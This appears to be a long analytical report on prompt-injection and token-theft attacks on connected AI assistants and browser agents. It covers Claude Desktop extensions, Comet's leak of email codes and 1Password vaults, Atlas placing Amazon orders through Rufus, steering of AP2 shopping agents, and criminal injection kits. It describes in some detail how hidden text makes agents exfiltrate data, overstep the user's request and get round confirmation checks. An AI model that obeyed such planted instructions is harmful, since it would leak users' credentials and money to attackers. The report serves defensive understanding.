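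Anthropic's defense also fits poorly with how it presented the extensions. Its launch post said they would make local servers "accessible to everyone—not just developers", and that users could install them without vetting any code because its team reviewed submissions for quality and security. In March, Anthropic's *Getting Started with Local MCP Servers on Claude Desktop* (2026) still referred to "Anthropic-reviewed tools", but the directory page for Desktop Commander warns that Anthropic can't verify that connectors will work as intended. Geordie AI suggests that distribution through a marketplace may lead users to assume more vetting than took place.

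CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) quoted outside experts who disagreed. Roy Ben Alta, the head of an AI company, said that agents are meant to combine actions and that businesses should control which extensions their staff install. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, blamed the lack of a confirmation step between a harmless data source and a tool that runs code. Paz told CSO Online that Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot all ask permission before doing anything the user didn't explicitly ask for. If so, an agent can combine tools and still check with the user first. But he gave no details of his tests, and his colleague Eyal Arazi noted that most competing agents run inside a browser, where a hijacked assistant can't directly run code on the computer.

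Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model that would make clear who secures each part of an AI tool. A reasonable version would hold users responsible for what they install and Anthropic responsible for showing them which combinations of connectors are dangerous. The user sees two separate permissions, often granted on different days, whereas Claude Desktop has information about which connectors are active together and what each can do. Geordie AI, which accepts much of Anthropic's argument, also thinks users need clearer warnings about risky combinations and more control over actions that cross from one connector to another.

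### Sandboxing and defaults since the report

Desktop Commander is still in Anthropic's directory and can still start programs. Lambros argued that Anthropic could hardly call the risk unavoidable, because it had built a sandbox for Claude Code, its coding agent, but not for the extensions. Some people disputed that the extensions had no sandbox at all. Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier* quotes one critic who accepted that Anthropic might run the extensions in a container, but said that this "falls noticeably short of what is expected from a sandbox."

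A sandbox strict enough to stop the attack would also stop Desktop Commander from doing much of what people install it for. Geordie AI instead proposes running all of Claude Desktop in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's main system. This would confine malicious code to the virtual machine, but Claude could still leak data from the connected calendar or mailbox.

Anthropic has since moved partly away from local extensions. In its guide to packaging a Model Context Protocol server for Claude Desktop, it now calls this the "secondary distribution path" and recommends remote connectors for the directory. A remote connector runs on someone else's server, so it doesn't by itself let Claude run commands on the user's computer. In mid-2026, Anthropic also stopped one edition of the desktop app, labeled "3P", from installing extensions from local files. Neither change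 sandboxes extensions that are already installed.

The larger change is that Claude will ask for fewer confirmations by default. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that "auto mode" would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, Claude doesn't ask the user to approve each action, and an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. A user who has never chosen "always allow" may therefore see no request before Claude acts.

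Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people are poor at reviewing such requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, though the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

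In Claude Code, auto mode also ignores any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so those commands still go through the check. If Claude Desktop treats extensions the same way, LayerX's attack would still face the check even after the user chose "always allow". Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but its published data covers only Claude Code.

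Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test hidden instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against current Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest models, so the test provides little evidence of what the check adds. Anthropic describes these attacks as attempts to make the agent deviate from the user's instructions. A request to "take care of" whatever is on the calendar is harder to judge, because the attacker's task may look like what the user wanted.

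Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says the check "can miss risky actions." Users who prefer to approve actions themselves can switch to manual mode or, where available, set a tool to "Always ask".

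## Browser assistants: from a web page to logged-in accounts and payments

The attack on Claude Desktop worked only if the user had connected a calendar and installed an extension that could run commands. An assistant built into a web browser needs neither, because it can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms on every site where the user is already logged in.

### Why the assistant can use every logged-in site

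When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. If the assistant opens Gmail in that browser, Gmail receives the same cookie and shows the user's mail.

A connector has a consent screen and a token whose scope the user can check, but a logged-in session usually permits everything the user can do on the site. The user may have logged in months before they began using the assistant. To estimate what an attacker could reach, they would have to remember every site where they are still logged in.

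Browsers normally keep sites apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, domain and port. Code from one origin can't read pages from another, even when both are open in the same browser. Without this rule, a malicious page could run a script that used the user's cookie to fetch their webmail in the background and copy the messages.

The rule restricts the code that pages run, and the assistant isn't page code. It reads pages as the user does, and people want it because it can carry information between sites, such as from a flight confirmation in the mailbox to an airline's check-in form. If it reads a stranger's comment on one site and then opens the mailbox in another tab, the text of both pages ends up in the model's context without any script crossing an origin, much as text from separate MCP servers does in the host.

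In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" against this kind of attack. The policy still protects the user from malicious scripts, but not from malicious text.

### Comet: from a Reddit comment to a Perplexity account

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant for it. In July 2025, they found that Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, passed part of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's instructions. They demonstrated the consequences with a comment on Reddit:

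1. The attacker posts a comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.
2. The user opens the discussion and clicks Comet's button for summarizing the page.
3. Comet opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads their email address.
4. Comet starts a new login with that address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
5. Comet opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the code.
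6. Comet posts the email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment. The attacker uses them to log in to the user's Perplexity account.

The user was already logged in to Perplexity, which would normally have prevented a new login at step 4. The researchers avoided this by using a variant of the site's address that the browser treated as a separate domain.

The assistant leaked the data by replying to the comment. One-time codes usually expire quickly, so a real attacker would have needed to monitor the discussion, either personally or with software. Chaikin and Sahib describe a single demonstration and give no success rate.

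A one-time code sent by email is meant to prove that the person logging in has access to the mailbox. In this attack, Comet read the code and passed it to an attacker who did not have that access. Many sites send login codes or password-reset links by email, so an assistant that can read the mailbox may also let an attacker into accounts that aren't open in the browser. A code from an authenticator app on a separate phone would not have been in Gmail for Comet to find.

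Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of attacks on five browser assistants, describes a broader use of the same weakness. In a test of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, the user asked for a summary of an inbox that contained a malicious email. The attack copied the user's Gmail, shared their whole Google Drive, and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts through password resets. Zenity claims the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. The overview is brief and partly promotional, but the password resets naturally extend what Brave showed with one code.

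Perplexity released a first fix within two days of Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on August 13 suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed the problem.

### Comet: from a meeting invitation to files and passwords

Zenity Labs published two more attacks on Comet on March 3, 2026. Both began with a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and hidden instructions further down. The instructions took effect when the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation.

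The first attack reached files on the user's computer. Browsers can open local files, but a website's code normally can't read them. Comet could, and the hidden instructions made it open sensitive files and send their contents to the attacker. The attack took less than a minute, according to Zenity's company post *PerplexedBrowser*. Comet produced internal safety warnings during the attack, but it detected the problem only after the data had left the computer.

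Zenity Labs' technical post, also titled *PerplexedBrowser*, describes the attack on 1Password, a password manager that had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025. Signing in to 1Password on a new device requires both the account password and a long Secret Key, which protects well against a thief who has learned only the password. But the 1Password extension in the user's own browser stayed unlocked for up to eight hours in the configuration the researchers tested, and it automatically signed the browser in to the 1Password website.

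Comet could therefore open the vault without knowing either secret. In one version of the attack, it searched for an entry, revealed the password and opened a web address containing the username and password. In another, it changed the password for the whole account to one the attacker had chosen, then sent the attacker the email address and Secret Key. The attacker could then sign in from another device, unless the account required a further login factor.

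Multi-factor authentication would have stopped that final login, but Zenity Labs points out that it would not have stopped Comet from copying passwords out of the unlocked vault. The extra factor protects the login step, and the user had already logged in to the vault.

If a user is logged in to a password manager, a hijacked assistant may be able to get the passwords stored in it, including those for sites where the user isn't logged in.

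### What Perplexity and 1Password changed

Zenity Labs reports that Perplexity improved its detection of prompt injection, made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation, and let users and companies block the assistant on sites they choose. Perplexity also blocked Comet's access to local files before the findings became public.

Perplexity's block on local files didn't depend on the model recognizing an attack, but Zenity bypassed it twice by writing the file's address in a different form. Perplexity had blocked the addresses in the report but not every address that led to the same files. Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, concludes that attackers can almost always find another way in as long as an agent follows untrusted instructions, but two bypasses are weak evidence for such a general claim.

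1Password said the root cause was Comet's design, according to Zenity, but it added two options. One turns off automatic sign-in to 1Password's website, and the other makes the extension ask before it fills in a password. The request appears in a pop-up that Comet can't see, so a hijacked assistant can't approve it for the user. Zenity Labs says the two options together would have prevented the attack. Both were off by default, which The Decoder notes left the standard configuration exposed.

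### Purchases on mock and real shops

Browsers and online shops often store the user's card and address, so an assistant that can use a logged-in session may also be able to spend money.

For *Scamlexity*, the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet added the watch to the cart, filled in the card and address saved in the browser, and completed the order without asking. In others, it refused or told the user to finish the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how many runs it made.

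This test showed that Comet could access the saved card details and did not reliably ask before handing them over. Both would help an attacker who could also inject text. The test itself did not involve prompt injection, because the user asked for the purchase and the shop contained no hidden instructions. No real shop charged the card. In a separate Guardio test, hidden text caused Comet to click a button that downloaded a harmless file, but the attack did not involve a purchase.

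Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* gives the clearest example of injected text causing a purchase. The researchers targeted ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which they considered the best protected of those they had tested. They planted a comment under a post on X that led Atlas to buy goods on Amazon and have them sent to the attacker's address.

OpenAI did not allow Atlas to click Amazon's final purchase button. According to SecurityWeek, Atlas instead filled the cart, changed the delivery address, and told Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. To Amazon, this looked like a logged-in customer using a normal feature. A check by Amazon before it sends an order to a new address would have been harder to avoid, because it would apply however the order was placed.

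SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI received the findings in January 2026 and acknowledged them. Zenity Labs describes the order as an unauthorized purchase on the real Amazon site with the victim's card. Both this purchase and Guardio's test were demonstrations by researchers, not documented thefts from ordinary customers.

### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to make such purchases safer. When an agent pays with a saved card, the shop can't tell what the user agreed to. AP2 records this in mandates, digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. Google introduced the protocol in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026.

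*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using it. If the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs the final items and price. The user reviews the purchase on a screen that no language model controls, then approves a checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the money. Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's signed checkout. If someone changes the price or attaches the payment mandate to another cart, the hashes no longer match and the payment fails.

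If the user won't be present, they sign "open" mandates in advance, which set limits such as a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees. The agent later finds a product and signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant and payment companies then check that the purchase stays within the limits.

The mandates protect against forged approvals, altered carts and repeated use of one approval. They can't establish that the cart contains what the user wanted, because the agent chose the product before anyone signed anything. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) quotes AP2's security document, which calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

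All the published attacks on AP2 described here are laboratory tests. Aviv and colleagues looked for a complete public deployment to examine, found none, and built their own.

### Steering a shopping agent

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) ran the earliest of these tests, reported in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built an AP2 shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for basketball shoes. Without an attack, it never ranked an irrelevant product first in ten trials. When a product's description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, though the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request in only six. The user would still have had to approve the purchase.

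Debi and colleagues also had a malicious user ask the agent for other customers' data. The agent disclosed some in two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

Louck and colleagues used Google's unmodified AP2 sample software and many more scenarios, with an honest user and a malicious merchant. The users and their payment details were fictional. The merchant's product descriptions tried to cause three kinds of harm:

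- **Retrieving another customer's payment methods.** The text told the agent to look up a second user in the wallet, and the agent did so in 90% of 50 trials.
- **Corrupting the cart.** The text told the agent to add an item, raise a price or redirect the payment, for example. This worked in 56% of 50 trials.
- **Steering the choice.** The text contained no instruction. It made a factual claim, such as that the cheaper product was discontinued and a more expensive one had replaced it. The agent recommended the expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials.

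The researchers improved the wording over three rounds, and the first two rates come from the last round. The initial rates were 32% and 14%. The 73.3% rate is for a newer model than the other two, and the same claims worked on the older model only 23.3% of the time. The three figures therefore don't describe the security of any single agent.

The lookup returned only card labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which an attacker can't charge. This still breaches another customer's privacy, and the mandates can't prevent it because the lookup happens before any cart exists. The wallet could refuse requests for data about anyone other than the logged-in user, a simple check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. Google accepted the leak as a moderate-severity bug, but the attack still worked on the current sample software when the researchers wrote their paper.

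Factual claims are harder to defend against because there is no command for the model to reject. Across seventeen Google models, they succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted on them in 41.1% of cases. Claude Opus 5 did so in only 1.2%, often because it checked availability with the merchant or suggested another product, as a careful human shopper probably would. False claims about stock can deceive human customers too, and Louck and colleagues had no human participants, so it's unclear how much more easily the other models are deceived than people.

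The researchers also tried the claims on Google's consumer assistant. It recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when they pasted the strongest sentence into the chat, but the expensive one in all twelve trials when it fetched the same sentence from a web page. It never recommended the expensive product when the page lacked that sentence. The assistant only made recommendations, not purchases. The results suggest that its filter checked what the user typed more closely than what came from the web.

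### What spending limits catch

The AP2 sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the mandates' limits empty, so the user's review of the cart is the main safeguard. The sample for absent users does set a list of payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues ran those checks on the purchases that merchants' claims had distorted in tests of 27 models:

| What the merchant's text achieved | Purchases | Effect of the limits |
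|---|---|---|
| Redirected the payment to the attacker | 634 | The list of payees blocked all of them |
| Raised the price from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum set at the original price blocked all of them |
| Added an item without raising the total | 597 | The maximum let all of them through |
| Promoted a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum blocked all of them, but a generous one would not |

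The limits worked well against crude theft, since an attacker who fools the agent still can't collect money if the payee isn't on the list. They worked poorly when the purchase looked ordinary. For example, a user who hasn't looked at prices might allow $500 for a laptop bag, and a dishonest merchant could then sell them a worse deal within that limit.

Louck and colleagues propose two additions. One compares the signed cart with what the merchant originally displayed, which catches changed prices and unexpected items. The other asks the user to confirm when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. This second check flagged all 68 attacks in which the agent had made the wrong choice, but this was almost guaranteed because every promoted product cost more. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate premium purchases for which the user had stated no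 budget.

The check triggered no approval requests for the eight legitimate purchases with a stated budget, because it treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount. The researchers claim that this removes unnecessary requests without weakening the protection. That is hard to accept, because a $500 budget would presumably also count as permission when a false claim moves the user from a $300 product to a $450 one.

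An attacker may also be able to change the limit before the user signs it. In a test by Aviv and colleagues, a user asked an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 while they were away. The merchant's catalog included a claim that the purchase might need up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool returned a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent then drafted a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on payees. Another part of the agent should have flagged these terms, but someone had changed its instructions to make it accept such explanations. The user approved the mandate, and the merchant charged $80 for the same camera.

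This attack needed a malicious merchant, control of the price tool and a badly maintained agent, so it is less likely than one using a misleading product description. But every signature was valid and the final price was within the signed limit. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, state when payees are unrestricted, and reject any amount above what the user asked for. The last check would have stopped the $80 mandate even if the user had been ready to approve it.

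## Real attacks: stolen connector tokens and criminal use of prompt injection

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, usually on their own test accounts. The main exceptions are the theft of Cline's release token and the attempts that Nakibly and Babo counted on GitHub. Criminals have also made much larger-scale use of the access that customers gave to AI products, but without tricking a model. In two well-documented cases, they broke into the company behind the product and stole the access tokens it stored for its customers.

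### Salesloft Drift and its customers' tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. The Record reports that Salesloft bought it in 2024, and that customers typically connect it to their other systems, including Salesforce, an online service that stores sales and support records. Investigators from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, worked out how the attacker got from Salesloft to its customers' data. Salesloft's *Trust Center* sets out four steps:

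1. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, copied material from several repositories and explored the company's systems.
2. The attacker got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform.
3. There, they took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.
4. They used those tokens to read the customers' data.

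SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains how the attackers moved from GitHub to AWS. Salesloft kept its deployment secrets in GitHub, so anyone who controlled the GitHub account could also get into its AWS environment.

The thefts from Salesforce began around August 8 and continued until at least August 18, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker first ran queries to count a company's accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then exported records in bulk and searched them for passwords and for keys to AWS and the data platform Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues think the attacker mainly wanted these credentials.

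Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The number that lost data could be lower.

Salesloft initially indicated that the campaign affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. Someone had used them on August 9 to read mail in a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in the product as potentially compromised, whichever service it was for.

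Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, and Google later revoked the email tokens. Customers who had connected other apps with API keys they managed themselves had to revoke each key in the app that issued it, because Salesloft couldn't do that for them.

Drift's AI had no known part in the thefts, although CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked them to a "third-party AI agent". The attacker could have done the same to any product that stored its customers' tokens. SpecterOps suggests most customers saw Drift as just another approved Salesforce app. They probably didn't realize their Salesforce records were only as safe as Salesloft's cloud.

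### Context.ai and Vercel

The second case began when an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, used a work account to sign up for Context.ai's AI Office Suite. Released in June 2025, the suite was a workspace in which AI agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications.

Both companies have described what happened next, in Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) and in a bulletin from Vercel (2026). Their accounts are compatible, but each company confirms only some of the steps:

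| Step | Context.ai's statement | Vercel's statement |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker entered Context.ai's AWS environment | Confirmed, in March 2026 | Says that someone compromised Context.ai |
| The attacker took users' access tokens | Likely, for some consumer users | Says the compromise involved the tool's Google Workspace app |
| The attacker entered Vercel's Google Workspace | Apparently with a stolen token | Confirmed, by taking over the employee's Google account |
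| The attacker entered the employee's Vercel account | Not mentioned | Confirmed |
| The attacker moved into internal systems and read customers' environment variables | Not mentioned | Confirmed |

Environment variables are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. Vercel calls the ones in this incident "non-sensitive", meaning only that customers had not marked them as sensitive. The company told customers to replace any keys, tokens or database credentials among them. It first identified a "limited subset" of customers as affected and later found a small number of other affected accounts.

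Neither statement explains how the attacker got from a token for one app to control of the employee's whole Google account. One guess is that the token let the attacker read the employee's email, including login codes or password-reset links, as Comet did in Brave's demonstration. The statements also don't explain how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account.

How the attack began is also uncertain. Trend Micro traces it to an infection at Context.ai around February 2026 by Lumma Stealer, a program that steals credentials. Neither company mentions the infection. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million, but a seller's claim is weak evidence of who broke in.

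Context.ai says that Vercel was not its customer, that the employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's Google settings appear to have permitted such a broad grant. Vercel traces the attack to Context.ai in its bulletin. The attacker could steal the token because Context.ai failed to protect it, but the employee's choice and Vercel's settings determined what the token could access at Vercel.

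Context.ai detected the intrusion in March, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and shut down the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken tokens. Shutting down an app doesn't cancel tokens that someone has copied, because the service that issued them will accept them until they expire or are revoked. Vercel warns that the compromise may have affected hundreds of the app's users across many organizations.

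The attacker does not seem to have tampered with any software. Vercel checked its npm packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found none compromised. It declared the incident closed on October 16, 2026.

### How token theft differs from prompt injection

A thief who has a token can send requests straight to Salesforce or Google without going through the assistant. No model reads these requests, so training a model to refuse malicious instructions doesn't help, and the assistant can't ask the user for confirmation. The thief doesn't have to wait for the user to ask about a meeting, and doesn't need an exit channel because the service sends the data directly to whoever made the request.

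A token thief can also see the results, unlike the sender of a malicious invitation. For example, the attacker who targeted Salesforce's customers could count the records before deciding what to export.

A stolen token may let an attacker do more than a hijacked assistant could. Suppose a calendar assistant gives its model only a tool for listing events, but its token also allows the holder to delete them. Hidden instructions can't make the model delete an event, because it has no tool for that, but a thief with the token can send the deletion request without the assistant. The token's scope is therefore the more important limit in a theft, while in an injection both the scope and the tools limit the attacker.

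A prompt injection has to work on each user's assistant separately, but one breach at the vendor can expose every customer whose tokens are stored there, including those who are careful about what their assistant reads. The breach is harder to carry out, though. The attacker spent months inside Salesloft's systems before using the tokens, whereas anyone can send an invitation containing an injection.

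Defenders can look for stolen tokens by checking where requests come from. Drift's genuine requests came from a known set of internet addresses, so Salesloft told customers to treat any successful use of a Drift token from another address as suspect. Larsen and colleagues also listed addresses the attacker had used, many of them on Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. An address check would not catch a hijacked assistant, because its requests still come from the vendor's usual servers.

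In both kinds of attack, the attacker's initial reach depends on what users have connected. Google said that the thief with Drift's email tokens could open only the accounts linked to Drift, not others in the same company. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Its Secureworks business had shut down its own Drift installation and all connected integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

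Customers can therefore reduce the damage from a vendor breach by connecting less, and tokens that have narrow permissions or expire quickly also help. But these measures limit only the first step, because an attacker can find a credential that opens systems beyond the original connection, as happened at Cline.

### Hidden instructions on live websites

There is less evidence of criminals using indirect prompt injection successfully. Security companies have found many malicious instructions on public websites, but usually can't tell whether any agent followed them.

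*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it. Unit 42 believed this was the first real example of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker. The target was an advertising company's reviewer, so the attack would not have given the scammer access to a user's email or files.

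Other pages that Unit 42 found were closer to the attacks on connected assistants, with hidden instructions to start payments, leak private information or delete data. The researchers rated these attacks by the attacker's goal, partly because they had limited information about which techniques worked. An attack they rated "critical" may therefore never have succeeded.

Google looked for hidden instructions on a larger scale, using an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that many of the instructions were pranks or harmless guidance for AI tools. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this relative increase doesn't show how common pages with malicious instructions are.

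Google's early scans picked up many research papers and security articles that merely quoted an injection. The search also left out social media, where researchers have planted several of their own attacks, such as the Reddit comment that hijacked Comet. Google found few advanced attacks on the pages it searched. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company's conclusion that attackers had not yet used researchers' 2025 data-theft methods at scale.

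The security company Forcepoint published findings in the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten sets of instructions that the company found on live websites. One was meant to obtain a secret API key, and another to make a coding agent delete files. A third contained a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and full directions for sending the money.

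Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani argued that this level of detail showed an attack ready for use, not a test. The detail is good evidence of what the attacker wanted, but a user would have lost money only if their agent could make payments, visited this page and followed the instructions without asking first.

Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggested organized tools, but neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint searched partly for stock phrases typical of crude injections, so it could easily have missed text as ordinary as the EchoLeak email.

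More attempts to trigger payments followed. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals can also buy software that writes the hidden instructions for them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes products advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The products generate malicious emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Sellers were also planning to put instructions inside online advertisements, so the instructions could appear on legitimate websites.

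The calendar tool closely resembles the researchers' attacks on Gemini and ChatGPT. It disguises the instructions as a meeting agenda in the body of an invitation. In Proofpoint's example, the instructions are for the assistant to upload financial data to a location the attacker controls and then delete the instructions. The invitation appeared on the recipient's calendar automatically, before they accepted it.

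Some of the products may not work. One PDF contained instructions to email out every spreadsheet, but they were in a part of the file that an agent might never read, and Proofpoint considered it debatable whether an agent would follow them. The company calls the methods experimental and had not seen criminals use this kind of hidden text regularly or on a large scale. Its caution is more convincing because it sells email security and so has a commercial interest in the threat.

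Proofpoint suspects criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Criminals have been much quicker to use AI themselves than to attack AI assistants. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers using generative models on an "industrial" scale. Ready-made tools could make attacks on assistants more common, because a buyer wouldn't need to understand how an assistant works to attack one.

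The reports from Google, Forcepoint and Proofpoint describe instructions and tools, but none identifies anyone who lost data or money because an assistant carried an attack from one connected app to another. The closest real case is still the Cline incident, which went through an automated job on GitHub rather than a user's personal apps.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. A company that scans the web can find a malicious page but can't see what an agent did after reading it. The user may not notice either, as with ShadowLeak, so the vendors are best placed to find out whether there were victims.

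## How the set of connectors determines an attacker's reach

A malicious calendar entry opened a window in one demonstration and ran a program on the user's computer in another. The possible effects depended on what else the user had connected to the assistant. The table below compares the main attacks in which an assistant followed instructions in an attacker's text. It leaves out the thefts from Salesloft and Context.ai because those attackers used stolen tokens instead.

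| Attack | Entry | Target | Exit channel | What the user did | Crossing from entry to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, open window | Calendar invitation | Home controls | None needed | Asked about meetings, then said thanks | Shown |
| Gemini, video stream | Calendar invitation or email | Zoom on the phone | The video call | Asked about meetings or emails | Shown |
| Gemini, Miggo's attack | Calendar invitation | Calendar | Text of a new event | Asked about the schedule | None, one connector |
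| EchoLeak | Email | Copilot's context, including files and chats | Image address | Asked a work question | Shown, within one search |
| AgentFlayer on ChatGPT | Uploaded file | Google Drive | Image address | Uploaded the file and asked for a summary | Shown |
| ShadowLeak | Email | The same mailbox | Web page request | Asked for research on the day's emails | Inferred for other connectors |
| ChatGPT, calendar attack | Calendar invitation | Mailbox | Outgoing email | Asked for help with the day and approved the actions | Shown |
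| ZombieAgent | Uploaded file, then memory | Mailbox | Choice among ready-made web addresses | Uploaded the file, then started a new chat | Shown |
| Claude and GitHub | Public issue | Private repositories | Pull request | Asked about open issues | Shown, within one connector |
| GitLost | Issue | Private repository | Public comment | Nothing | Shown, within one service |
| Cline | Issue title | Command line, then release credentials | The attacker's own code | Nothing | First two steps shown, the rest inferred |
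| Claude Desktop | Calendar event | Command line | None needed | Asked Claude to take care of the latest events | Shown |
| Comet, Reddit attack | Comment on a web page | Perplexity account and Gmail | Reply to the comment | Clicked the summary button | Shown |
| Comet, 1Password attack | Calendar invitation | Password vault | Web address | Asked Comet to deal with the invitation | Shown |

All fourteen attacks started with text that someone other than the user could write, and six of them started in a calendar. In twelve, the user made an everyday request that brought the text into the model's context. In the other two, GitLost and Cline, an automated job started the agent without a user request. Several attacks stayed within one connector or service, so a user who has linked only a mailbox or a calendar can still lose data.

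The attacks differ most in how they sent the data out, whether through images, web pages, emails, calendar events or a video call. A vendor that blocks one of these channels may leave the others open.

Researchers rarely publish the pairs of apps that they tried unsuccessfully, so the table can't show what share of pairs is vulnerable. It also omits some pairs that have worked. Brodt and colleagues list an attack called IdentityMesh, in which a GitHub issue led Comet to leak Gmail messages, and another in which a Jira ticket led the coding assistant Cursor to leak credentials. In ForcedLeak, the attacker's text reached Salesforce's AI agent through a web form for sales inquiries, and customer records could leave through an approved web domain that had expired and cost $5 to buy.

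### Counting the routes

A route is a pair made of one entry connector and one target connector in the same session, meaning that the assistant can read from the first and act through the second. If a session has E entry connectors and T target connectors, the number of routes is

E × T,

because text from any entry can in principle lead to a tool call on any target. The count includes routes from a connector to itself, like the one from calendar to calendar in Miggo's attack.

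A new connector that only brings in outside text, such as a news reader, adds T routes. One that is only a target adds E. A connector that is both adds

(E + 1)(T + 1) − ET = E + T + 1.

T routes run from the new connector to the existing targets, E run from the existing entries to the new connector, and one runs from the new connector to itself.

Suppose a user has connected a calendar, email, shared documents and home controls. Outsiders can write to the first three, which also hold private data, so each is both an entry point and a target. The home controls are only a target. That gives 3 × 4 = 12 routes from an entry point to a target. If the user adds a code host such as GitHub, which is also both, there are 4 × 5 = 20. The code host adds eight routes here, but would have added only one if it had been the user's first connector.

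The user can reduce the total without disconnecting anything by dividing the connectors between separate sessions:

| Arrangement | Routes | Entries that lead to the home controls |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 4 × 5 = 20 | All four |
| Calendar with home; email, documents and code together | 2 + 9 = 11 | Calendar |
| Home alone; the other four together | 0 + 16 = 16 | None |
| Every connector alone | 4 | None |

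The arrangement with eleven routes cuts the total nearly in half, but it keeps the route from the calendar to the home controls, through which Nassi and colleagues opened a window. The arrangement with sixteen routes removes every route to the home controls. It is therefore better for someone who worries more about an intruder than about leaked documents.

Splitting connectors across sessions also makes the assistant less useful. If the calendar is in one session and the mailbox is in another, the assistant can't find an invoice and add a reminder for its due date.

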